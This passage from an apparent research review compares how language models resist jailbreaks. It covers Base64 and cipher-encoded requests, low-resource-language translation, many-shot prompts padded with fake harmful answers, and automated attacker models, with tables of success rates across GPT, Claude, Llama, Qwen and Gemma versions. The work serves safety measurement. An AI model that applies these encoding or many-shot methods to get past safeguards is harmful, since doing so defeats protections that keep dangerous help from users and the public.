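GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo differed in more than their ability to decode. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Some other jailbreaks also worked less often on GPT-4. With one popular role-play prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 97% of the 32 requests and GPT-4 to 75%. A general tendency to comply with harmful requests therefore does not explain GPT-4's results in Base64. But GPT-4 was also better at following complicated instructions, including those that came with the encoded text, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that ability from the effect of being able to decode.

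### The cipher test of summer 2023

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) compared the June 2023 versions of the same two models on more encodings, in both English and Chinese. They took 199 requests in each of 11 domains from a Chinese safety benchmark and translated them into English. The domains include crime, privacy, insults and mental health. Some requests are ordinary questions, such as whether long phone use harms eyesight, and the danger is that the model will answer cruelly or give bad advice. The study's unsafe rate is therefore broader than an attack success rate.

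The most detailed results are for the crime domain. For each encoding, two people read 50 replies and judged whether each was valid, meaning natural and relevant to the request. GPT-4 then graded the replies to all 199 requests as safe or unsafe. Its grades agreed with human judgments 96.3% of the time on average. These are the English results, in percent:

| Encoding | GPT-3.5 Turbo: valid | GPT-4: valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unsafe | GPT-4: unsafe |
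|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ASCII | 48 | 100 | 37.2 | 68.3 |
| Caesar, 3 places | 0 | 94 | not reported | 73.4 |
| Morse | 0 | 86 | not reported | 55.3 |
| Atbash | 0 | 24 | not reported | not reported |

ASCII encoding writes each character as its number in a standard computer code, and Atbash reverses the alphabet. The researchers did not report unsafe rates where a model produced few or no valid replies. Across all 11 domains, the average unsafe rate in ASCII was 23.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for GPT-4.

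ASCII is the only English encoding that both models could use, so we can repeat the earlier calculation for it. Dividing the percentage of unsafe answers by the percentage of requests the model could handle gives about 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (37.2/48) and about 68% for GPT-4 (68.3/100). GPT-4 gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers overall, but no more relative to the requests it could handle. This again suggests that GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers mainly because it could read more of the requests.

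The ratio is only rough, partly because the unsafe rate and the valid rate come from different samples. The valid rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is based on 50 replies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 61%. That would put the ratio anywhere from about 60% to more than 100%. A real share can't exceed 100%, but this ratio can because the unsafe rate also counts invalid replies, some of which the grader may have called unsafe. The grader was also less accurate here, at 79.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASCII replies compared with 98% on GPT-4's.

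The result also depends on what counts as reading the encoded text. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 harmless instructions in ASCII, 59% of its replies were valid but only 37% were correct or reasonable answers. Dividing its unsafe rate by the share of valid replies gives 63%, while dividing by the share of correct or reasonable answers gives just over 100%. The choice hardly matters for GPT-4, which gave valid replies to all 100 instructions and correct or reasonable answers to 98. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4 was more cautious than GPT-3.5 Turbo about what it could read, or about equally cautious.

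In Chinese, GPT-4 appears to have been more cautious about crime than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it read the encoded text better. The researchers wrote each character as its number in Unicode, the international standard for text. GPT-4's valid rate was 98% and its unsafe rate 10.7%, compared with 72% and 26.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But averaged over all 11 domains, GPT-4's unsafe rate with this encoding was higher, at 45.2% compared with 17.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

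### Harmful examples in the prompt

The prompts in Yuan and colleagues' main test included a few examples of harmful answers. This matters a great deal, because a model may imitate the examples it sees. To check, the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, which changed the unsafe rates in the crime domain as follows, in percent:

| Model | Encoding | Harmful examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
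| GPT-3.5 Turbo | ASCII | 37.2 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4 | ASCII | 68.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | Caesar, 3 places | 73.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4 | Morse | 55.3 | 39.7 |

With harmless examples, GPT-4 was much safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo in ASCII, even though it read ASCII better. The original ASCII result therefore shows that GPT-4 was more easily led to respond unsafely when a prompt combined an encoding it could read with harmful examples, not that better decoding makes a model less safe in general. The harmful examples had little effect in plain English, where GPT-4's unsafe rate was only 1.0%.

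The Caesar and Morse results are better evidence of mismatched generalization. When the examples were harmless, GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the requests in Caesar cipher and two fifths of those in Morse code, compared with none in ordinary English. Some of this may be due to other instructions in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt with only a pretence of using a cipher and no encoded text, and GPT-4's unsafe rate was 70.9%, which its ability to decode can't explain.

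They also ran smaller tests on other models. Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model that summer, gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII requests about crime, none of them unsafe, even though the prompt included the harmful examples. This is a clear case of a model reading an encoding without becoming unsafe in it. Anthropic may have included such text in its safety training, or Claude 2's refusals may have generalized to it from ordinary language, but we can't tell which from this test.

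Most of the remaining models could not be included in the comparison. Falcon 180B and the two larger Llama 2 chat models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, produced no valid replies in ASCII. The researchers also invented encodings based on random substitutions of letters or characters, but these did not work on the models they tried, even with more than ten examples in the prompt. They concluded that models in 2023 mostly relied on ciphers that had appeared in their pretraining data.

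### Changing the conditions for a single model

Comparing two models always leaves some doubt about which of their many differences matters. Testing one model under different conditions avoids part of this problem. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o read Base64 perfectly but seldom gave harmful answers to requests written in it. The model was more vulnerable to some less familiar ciphers that it read almost as well. Safety training that covered Base64 but not the other ciphers would produce this pattern, though nobody outside OpenAI can check what the training included.

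Another approach is to switch a model's reasoning on and off. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely to answer harmful requests in complicated encodings with reasoning switched on, although reasoning may have helped it resist requests in the simplest encodings. Because the model was the same, differences in pretraining or safety training can't explain the result. But besides affecting decoding, reasoning gives a model room to follow other instructions in the prompt and to consider whether it should answer. A complicated encoding may also overload the model's judgment as well as hide the request.

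The most direct test would be to count one model's refusals before and after it learns an encoding. He et al. taught Llama 3.1 8B five ciphers but did not count its refusals. Anyone repeating their training to count refusals would also have to check that the training itself had not made the model less likely to refuse. Even training on harmless material can do this. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that three open models gave more harmful answers in plain English after further training on an ordinary set of instructions.

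### Open models in 2026

The same paper includes a small test of Base64 on open models. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 8B because it could not decode Base64. They sent 150 harmful requests in Base64 to two larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They graded the replies with StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier that gives 0 for a refusal or a harmless reply and 1 for full and specific help with a harmful request. The smaller model averaged 0.14 and the larger 0.11. About 21% of the smaller model's replies and 18% of the larger model's scored above 0.3.

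Base64 had a limited effect on two models that could read at least some of it. The larger model did no worse than the smaller one, though the difference between them is within run-to-run variation. The 7-billion-parameter model in the same family could not read Base64 when Zhang and colleagues tested it. In this family, the ability to read Base64 therefore seems to appear between 7 and 14 billion parameters, along with some harmful answers. However, the two teams checked decoding differently, and neither reports how often the smallest model gives harmful answers in Base64.

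Zhang and colleagues also tested text in mathematical bold, a set of Unicode characters that look like ordinary bold letters but have different codes. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Tülu 3 8B all read it perfectly, and refused 59, 86 and 44 respectively of 100 harmful requests written this way. Mistral 7B couldn't read it at all and refused all 100, along with every harmless request. The earlier calculation would count all 100 harmful requests as readable to Mistral and wrongly rate it as perfectly cautious. To separate reading from complying, researchers therefore need a measure of reading that doesn't depend on the model's reply to the request.

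Bin Safi's multiple-choice test gives the model no opportunity to refuse, so it can be used to compare the requests a model understands with the ones it doesn't. A model was about twice as likely to refuse a rewritten request when it could identify what the request meant, but it still failed to refuse 82% of the requests it understood.

Harmful answers were rare. Of 12,000 replies to requests in original and rewritten form, 548 stayed on topic and did not refuse, and only 116 of these contained specific and usable harmful content. Bin Safi cut off the replies after 96 tokens (fragments of text), which could have cut out some harmful content. But when models could write up to 256 tokens, the rate still did not exceed 4% for any combination of model and rewriting type.

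The results for Google's Gemma models give an idea of what happens as models get better at handling rewritten text. The table shows how they responded to 200 harmful requests in Arabic script and in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, in percent:

| Model | Refused in Arabic script | Refused in Arabizi | Answered on topic in Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 93 | 56 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | 4 | 0 |
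| Gemma 3 4B | 97 | 24 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 | 42 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97 | 74 | 14 |

The smallest model is an exception, and may have been refusing text it did not understand, as Mistral did. From 2 billion parameters upwards, larger models give fewer off-topic replies and more refusals and on-topic answers. The balance between answering and refusing hardly changes across the three largest models, where on-topic answers make up between 16% and 19% of replies that engage with the request. These models come from two generations and differ in more than size. Most on-topic answers in the study were harmless.

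GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023. It gave 11 times as many harmful answers in Base64 as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but also about 10 times as many refusals. A study that reported only one of these counts would give a misleading picture of how cautious GPT-4 was compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

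## Released models: whether greater capability brings more or fewer successful attacks

Since 2023, researchers have run the same attacks on dozens of released models, which can reveal trends that comparing only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 cannot. More capable models have generally been harder to persuade to give harmful answers. But most of the attacks used ordinary language, and a model that resists those may still answer harmful requests written in an encoding it has only just learned to read.

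### Persuasion and the capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. In each pair, the attacker wrote prompts meant to get the target to answer harmful requests. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human testers, with tactics such as role play, emotional appeals and spreading a request over several turns. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and one harmful answer counted as a success.

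Safety-trained models often refuse to help attack other models, so the researchers first removed the attacking models' refusals. They gave every target model the same safety instructions. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had a higher exam score and less often when the target did. The success rate fell steeply once a target outscored the strongest attacker, which got about 62%. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, as we might expect if the attacks work by persuasion.

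Panfilov and colleagues found that they could predict success from the difference between the two scores. They converted each score p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Their median fit across the targets was

log-odds of attack success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

Converted back to percentages, this gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. For an attacker that scores 62% on the exam, it predicts the following:

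| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

The trend also held for models not used to fit it. A curve fitted only to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which outscored every attacker.

The three Llama 2 chat models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, all early models from Meta, did not follow the trend. They resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, even when the attacker was far more capable. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 is too ready to refuse in general, and that Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Later Llama models followed the trend. A developer can therefore make a fairly weak model hard to persuade, though in Llama 2's case this made the model somewhat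 less helpful.

These exceptions also make the main trend harder to interpret. Companies that build more capable models may also do more safety training, and an exam score can't separate the effects of the two. The computing power used for safety training might be a better measure of a target's defences, but developers rarely publish it.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about encoded text, because its attackers wrote mostly in ordinary language, which every target could read. It therefore measured how well models resist requests they already understand. Encoded attacks might instead succeed more often at first as capability increases and models learn to decode, and less often only as capability increases further.

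The same curve implies that a released model can become less safe without changing, because attackers can use newer, more capable open models against it, which shifts the capability gap in their favour. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers, by contrast, will succeed less often as models overtake them. If so, a failed attempt by a human tester will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

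### Model size and training against attacks

Larger models tend to score higher on exams, but size alone doesn't reliably protect them from attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers, such as spam filters, so that they could check each answer without a judge. The attacks added a short string of text fragments to the prompt to make the model change its answer. They counted only examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack, to avoid mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

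The effect of size varied by task. When Pythia models classified film reviews, a strong attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam classification, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

These classifiers had no safety training. Howe and colleagues also tried to get past the refusals of Qwen2.5 chat models, which do have safety training, and each larger model resisted better than the next smaller one. They think this is because larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training.

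Their experiments with adversarial training, in which a model trains on successful attacks, support this explanation. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, although each round took more computing power.

The researchers also tested whether this protection carried over to attacks left out of training. They trained Pythia spam classifiers against attack strings at the end of a prompt, then tested them with the string in other positions. When the string came 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their new robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the start, the training gave little protection at any model size.

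Larger models therefore seem better at extending their protection to slightly unfamiliar inputs, but not to very unfamiliar ones. This suggests that a larger model's refusals might extend further into newly readable encodings, though a misplaced string is only loosely analogous to a cipher. The models were also small by current standards. At every size tested, attackers gained when both sides doubled their computing power, but their advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

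### Reasoning ability

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. It tested them with five sets of harmful requests and 56 jailbreak techniques, using about 4.6 million queries. The three safest models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, all write out their reasoning before they answer.

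Larger models were not consistently safer, and in most families they were more vulnerable. This appears to contradict Howe and colleagues' result for chat models and the trend Panfilov and colleagues found. However, Li and colleagues ranked each model partly by its worst result under several extra attacks. Some of these attacks controlled the opening words of the model's reply, which Panfilov's attackers could not do.

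The safest models may also have had the best safety training, so the ranking doesn't establish that reasoning made them safe. A better test uses models whose reasoning a user can switch on and off. These are the attack success rates for four of them on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks, in percent:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on: final answer | Reasoning on: reasoning or answer |
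|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Average | 9.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |

Li and colleagues count a reply as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content. By that standard, reasoning made three of the four models much less safe. The average hardly changes if only final answers are counted, because some models wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then refused. The right measure depends on whether users can see the reasoning.

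Reasoning helped more clearly against attacks that controlled the start of the reply. In one such test, GPT-OSS-120B gave no harmful responses with full reasoning, but attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time when it reasoned only briefly or not at all. Several models recovered from a harmful opening by reconsidering the request as they reasoned.

Teaching a model to reason can also weaken its refusals, even on inputs that its original safety training covered. DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 70B further on reasoning text from its own R1 model. In one test that added text to the end of the prompt, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time before this training and 58.6% after it. The extra training probably weakened refusals that had previously worked, rather than just enabling the model to read a new kind of request, since the prompts were in plain English.

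Base64 methods raised the attack success rate 4.4-fold for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, one of the three safest models. Two prompts that combined Base64 with other techniques raised the rate 4.1-fold for GPT-OSS-20B, the safest model. A model that is safe on average can therefore still be vulnerable to one encoding. But the multiples do not show how often the attacks succeeded, since a fourfold rise could be from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. The combined prompts also mix encoding with instructions that may create competing objectives, as in many earlier experiments.

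Commercial models of late 2025 also differed widely. When Li and colleagues tried to control the start of the model's reply, the attack success rate on one set of requests was 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. General capability does not easily explain differences this large among leading models, which may come partly from what each company's interface lets users do.

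### Obfuscated requests to Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested much more capable models, all from Anthropic. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, then added Fable 5.1 some months later. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy and cybersecurity.

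There were four kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacker model tries several versions of a request, keeps the promising ones and develops them further. Repeated refinement is a simpler loop in which the attacker rewrites its prompt after each refusal. One-shot persuasion rewords the request once, without feedback from the target. The last kind puts each request into six fixed templates, which include Base64 and letter ciphers as well as role play and other disguises. These are the shares of attempts that produced a confirmed harmful answer, in percent:

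| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Repeated refinement (part of the requests) | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Six fixed templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |

The fixed templates failed almost completely. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5.

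Franco pooled the six templates, so the success rate for encodings alone could be higher than these figures, but not by much. Each template accounts for 7,826 attempts, so even if one encoding had produced all 80 successes against Opus 4.8, its success rate would have been 1.0%. The equivalent limit for Fable 5 is 0.2%. By comparison, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of Base64 requests in the spring of 2023. The requests and grading were different, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

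The table exaggerates the gap between the templates and tree search, because it counts six attempts per request for the templates and only one for an entire search. Against Opus 4.8, the templates succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. That is still at least an eightfold difference, compared with fiftyfold in the published rates.

Franco concludes that modern safety training has largely closed these well-known holes. That is plausible, but the low rates could have other causes. The models could probably decode the text, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already read a good deal of Base64. But they or the filters around them may have blocked encoded text whether or not it was harmful, as happened with several earlier Claude models on Base64Bench. Franco did not send harmless requests in the same encodings, so we can't tell whether the refusals depended on what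 the requests said.

### Changes from one version to the next

Tree search and one-shot persuasion are the only attacks Franco ran against all three models. Their combined success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest and most capable of the three.

Some success rates fell and others rose, which the combined rate doesn't show. With tree search, success on child-safety requests fell from 18.6% for Opus 4.8 to 10.2% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Fable 5.1. With one-shot persuasion, success on requests about crime and fraud fell from 4.9% for Opus 4.8 to 0.5% for Fable 5, then rose to 15.7% for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests, such as those for help exploiting software. Both Fable models almost always resisted these, but Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests that could pass for ordinary professional work.

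The comparison between the two Fable models has a problem because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. According to Panfilov and colleagues, a more capable attacker should succeed more often even if the target is no weaker. Franco replies that a better attacker should raise success fairly evenly, whereas success rose steeply for persuasion and fell by almost half for child safety under tree search. This is a reasonable argument that the target model changed, but the size of the change remains uncertain.

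Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company's report on its own tests, published with the model, also describes mixed results. The underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It performed about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations, and safety instructions in the Claude app improved its behaviour.

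Fable 5.1 therefore seems to have become more capable but somewhat less safe, which counts against the idea that each more capable version will automatically be safer. It isn't evidence of mismatched generalization, though, because the loss of safety appeared in ordinary language, which safety training covers.

### Refusing more often and resisting better

Part of the difference between these models comes from how often they replied at all. Franco recalculated the success rates after leaving out attempts that got an empty reply, with these results in percent:

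| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search: all attempts | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Tree search: attempts with a reply | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| One-shot persuasion: all attempts | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| One-shot persuasion: attempts with a reply | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Under tree search, Fable 5 looked much safer than Opus 4.8, mainly because it more often gave no reply. When the two models did reply, they were almost equally likely to give a harmful answer. Under persuasion, Fable 5 remained much safer even among attempts that got a reply, so missing replies can't explain that difference.

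Silence is real protection, unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent safety in Base64, which can disappear when a model learns to decode the text. But silence makes a model less useful if it also withholds replies to harmless requests. Franco tested only harmful ones, so we cannot calculate a harm gap for these models. The corrected rates are also rough, because each model replied to a different selection of prompts. If Fable 5 stayed silent on the requests that were easiest to recognise as harmful, the ones it answered were harder cases than those Opus 4.8 answered.

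### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test, both run without the classifiers that normally surround the model. One uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. The other uses attackers that adapt over several turns. Astra did better than its predecessors on both, which OpenAI credits to new training methods.

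In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favour the newer model. If testers choose prompts that worked on an older model, that model will do badly on them, and a new model with different weaknesses will look better even if it is no safer overall. According to the system card, the fixed prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The unused attacker and the adaptive tests reduce this problem, since their prompts did not come from Astra's training.

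A model passes the adaptive test only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of an attacker's attempts. A model that resisted 99% of attempts, each independent of the others, would pass a series of 100 only 37% of the time. Single-attempt rates like those for Franco's templates can therefore look reassuring even when a determined attacker has a good chance of succeeding.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards switched on. In a cybersecurity test that gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls, the model was about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. These results are for the whole system, including classifiers that block some requests, so they don't conflict with the finding that the model itself had become easier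 to persuade.

These results don't establish how the models handle encoded requests. The Astra card classifies its jailbreak prompts by type of harm and by attacker, but doesn't specify whether any were encoded. The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card has separate entries for child safety, mental health, elections and several kinds of agent, but none for encoded input. Developers may well test encoded requests privately, but without published rates for each encoding, outsiders can't compare a model's refusals with its ability to decode.

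### Known encodings, new ciphers and different judges

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that older models could not follow ciphers learned from the prompt, but that several newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.5, remain vulnerable to varying degrees to harmful requests written in them. Wei and colleagues' argument predicts this result.

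This contrasts with the near-total failure of Franco's templates, perhaps because Base64 and simple letter ciphers have been familiar jailbreaks since 2023 and developers have had years to add them to safety training. Developers cannot add each of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet. Overload could also contribute to the difference.

The two studies have no model in common, so their results may also differ because of the models rather than the encodings. Fable 5 might resist new ciphers as well as it resists Base64, and Claude Sonnet 4 might be vulnerable to both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same model with both known and new encodings, and include harmless requests in each to check that the model can read them.

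The published rates also don't rule out that an attacker that could change its encoding after each failure might do better than the fixed templates, which used encodings but could not respond to refusals. Franco's most successful attackers could respond to refusals, but in the published examples their success depended on how they framed a request and not on any encoding.

The studies are even harder to compare because they use different judges. Panfilov and colleagues used a single automatic judge and counted a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. Li and colleagues took a majority of nine verdicts from one guard model. Franco required at least four of five judge models to agree. The strictest of the five labeled 20.0% of the suspected successes harmful, and the most lenient labeled 66.5%. Opus 4.8's combined success rate for tree search and persuasion would be 10.4% if one vote were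 enough and 1.4% if all five judges had to agree.

The choice of threshold can change which model looks safer. If one or two votes are enough to count an attack as a success, Opus 4.8 is easier to attack than Fable 5.1, but if three or more are required, Fable 5.1 is easier to attack. Fable 5 is the safest of the three at every threshold.

Franco's panel also saw only replies that a faster automatic scorer had already flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover harmful answers the scorer had missed. This is a particular problem for encoded requests, because a model may answer in the same encoding and the scorer may fail to read it. The study does not show how often this happened, but with only 17 confirmed successes against Fable 5, a few dozen missed answers would raise the rate severalfold.

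## Case reports from other new skills: languages, long prompts, images, code and reasoning

If safety training tends to fall behind new skills, this should also happen with skills other than reading ciphers that language models have learned, such as understanding less common languages, taking in very long prompts, interpreting pictures and sound, running code, and reasoning at length. Researchers have found safety failures after models gained several of these skills. In some cases the safety training did not cover the new skill, and in others the model lost refusals that had worked before.

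### Less common languages

A model picks up languages from its pretraining text, much as it picks up Base64. GPT-4 learned enough Zulu and Scots Gaelic to answer questions in them, at a time when most safety work focused on English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested whether its refusals held in such languages. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, into 12 languages. They sent these to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and sorted them by hand into the three groups that Wei and colleagues had used.

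The table gives some of the results, in percent. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for Base64, leaving out the unclear replies.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of readable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 76 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 49 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 47 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 14 |
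| Thai | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 | 11 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1 |

GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Scots Gaelic, but only because its Hmong was so poor. It hardly ever refused a request in Hmong. A later model that handled Hmong better but refused requests just as rarely would have been far more dangerous in that language.

The last column probably overstates the problem for Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 often replied by naming the language or translating the request into English, and these replies counted as unclear even when it had read the request correctly. Poor machine translation may also have caused some of the unclear replies.

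The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the four rarest languages. That gives the attacker four attempts, whereas the English figure of 1% is for one attempt, so the 53% for Zulu alone is a fairer comparison. The amount of text available in a language is also only a rough guide to how safe the model is in it. Hindi, which the study classes as high-resource, had a higher rate of harmful answers (6.5%) than Ukrainian (2.3%), which it puts in the middle group.

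Yong and colleagues consider this a case of mismatched generalization, and it is a clearer one than most tests of encoded text. They translated the requests and added no instructions to get around refusals, so competing objectives are an unlikely explanation. However, they couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and they say they established how the attack works but not why.

They told OpenAI before publishing in October 2023, and their paper does not report a response. The general problem has persisted. The three models that Aziz and colleagues studied in 2026 refused about half as many harmful requests in rare languages as in common ones. Those models are not descendants of GPT-4, so the results don't show whether or when OpenAI closed the gap in its models.

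The same experiment suggests that one gap in encoded text closed much faster. In Base64, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the 520 requests and refused almost all the rest. An earlier version had given harmful answers to 34% of Wei and colleagues' Base64 requests that spring. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against this attack. If so, it did so within about five months. But the same June version gave unsafe answers to a quarter of Yuan and colleagues' requests in Caesar cipher, even when the examples in the prompt were harmless. The studies used different requests and instructions, so they are only loosely comparable, but OpenAI seems to have protected GPT-4 against Base64 requests without protecting it against ciphers in general.

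Safety gaps in low-resource languages are harder to fix than gaps in encodings. Blocking all Base64 in a chat window would inconvenience only a few programmers. But about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, and a model that refused everything in Zulu would be useless to people who speak only Zulu.

### Long prompts

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023 it was typically around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models could take in a million tokens or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which summarizes research on an attack that this growth made possible. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, and the model imitates them.

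The full paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), reports that the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. Around 128 examples were enough to make all five models in a comparison, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give undesirable answers to a personality questionnaire. The longest prompts were about 70,000 tokens, too long for an early 2023 model with a 4,000-token context window.

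Anil and colleagues found that the attack's success followed a power law. In simplified form, for a typical request,

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of a particular harmful answer and n is the number of examples. C depends on how unlikely the answer is to begin with, and α depends on how fast the model learns from the examples. K is a constant that limits how likely the answer can become.

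Safety training could change C, α or both, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. These are invented numbers, but they make the pattern easy to see:

| Examples in the prompt | Original model | C doubled to 16 | α reduced to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 2% |

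Doubling C makes the model look extremely safe on short prompts, but an attacker can undo the change by using four times as many examples. Reducing α gives lasting protection. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training changed C but did not reduce α. Training the model to refuse this particular attack also failed to stop it when the prompt was long enough.

Larger models needed fewer examples. Panfilov and colleagues later found the opposite trend for persuasion, which more capable targets resisted better. A likely reason is that this attack relies on the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which tends to improve with size. Performance on harmless tasks followed the same kind of power law, so a developer who stopped the attack by weakening this ability might make the model worse at ordinary work.

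Mismatched generalization explains some of this. Safety training probably contained few prompts this long, although the developers haven't published enough to confirm it. When Anil and colleagues changed the layout of the examples, the attack seemed to work better, and they suggest that the new layouts were less like the safety training data. But training on the attack itself didn't solve the problem, which suggests that poor coverage isn't the only cause. The examples also work directly against the model's refusals, because the model has learned to continue patterns in its prompt.

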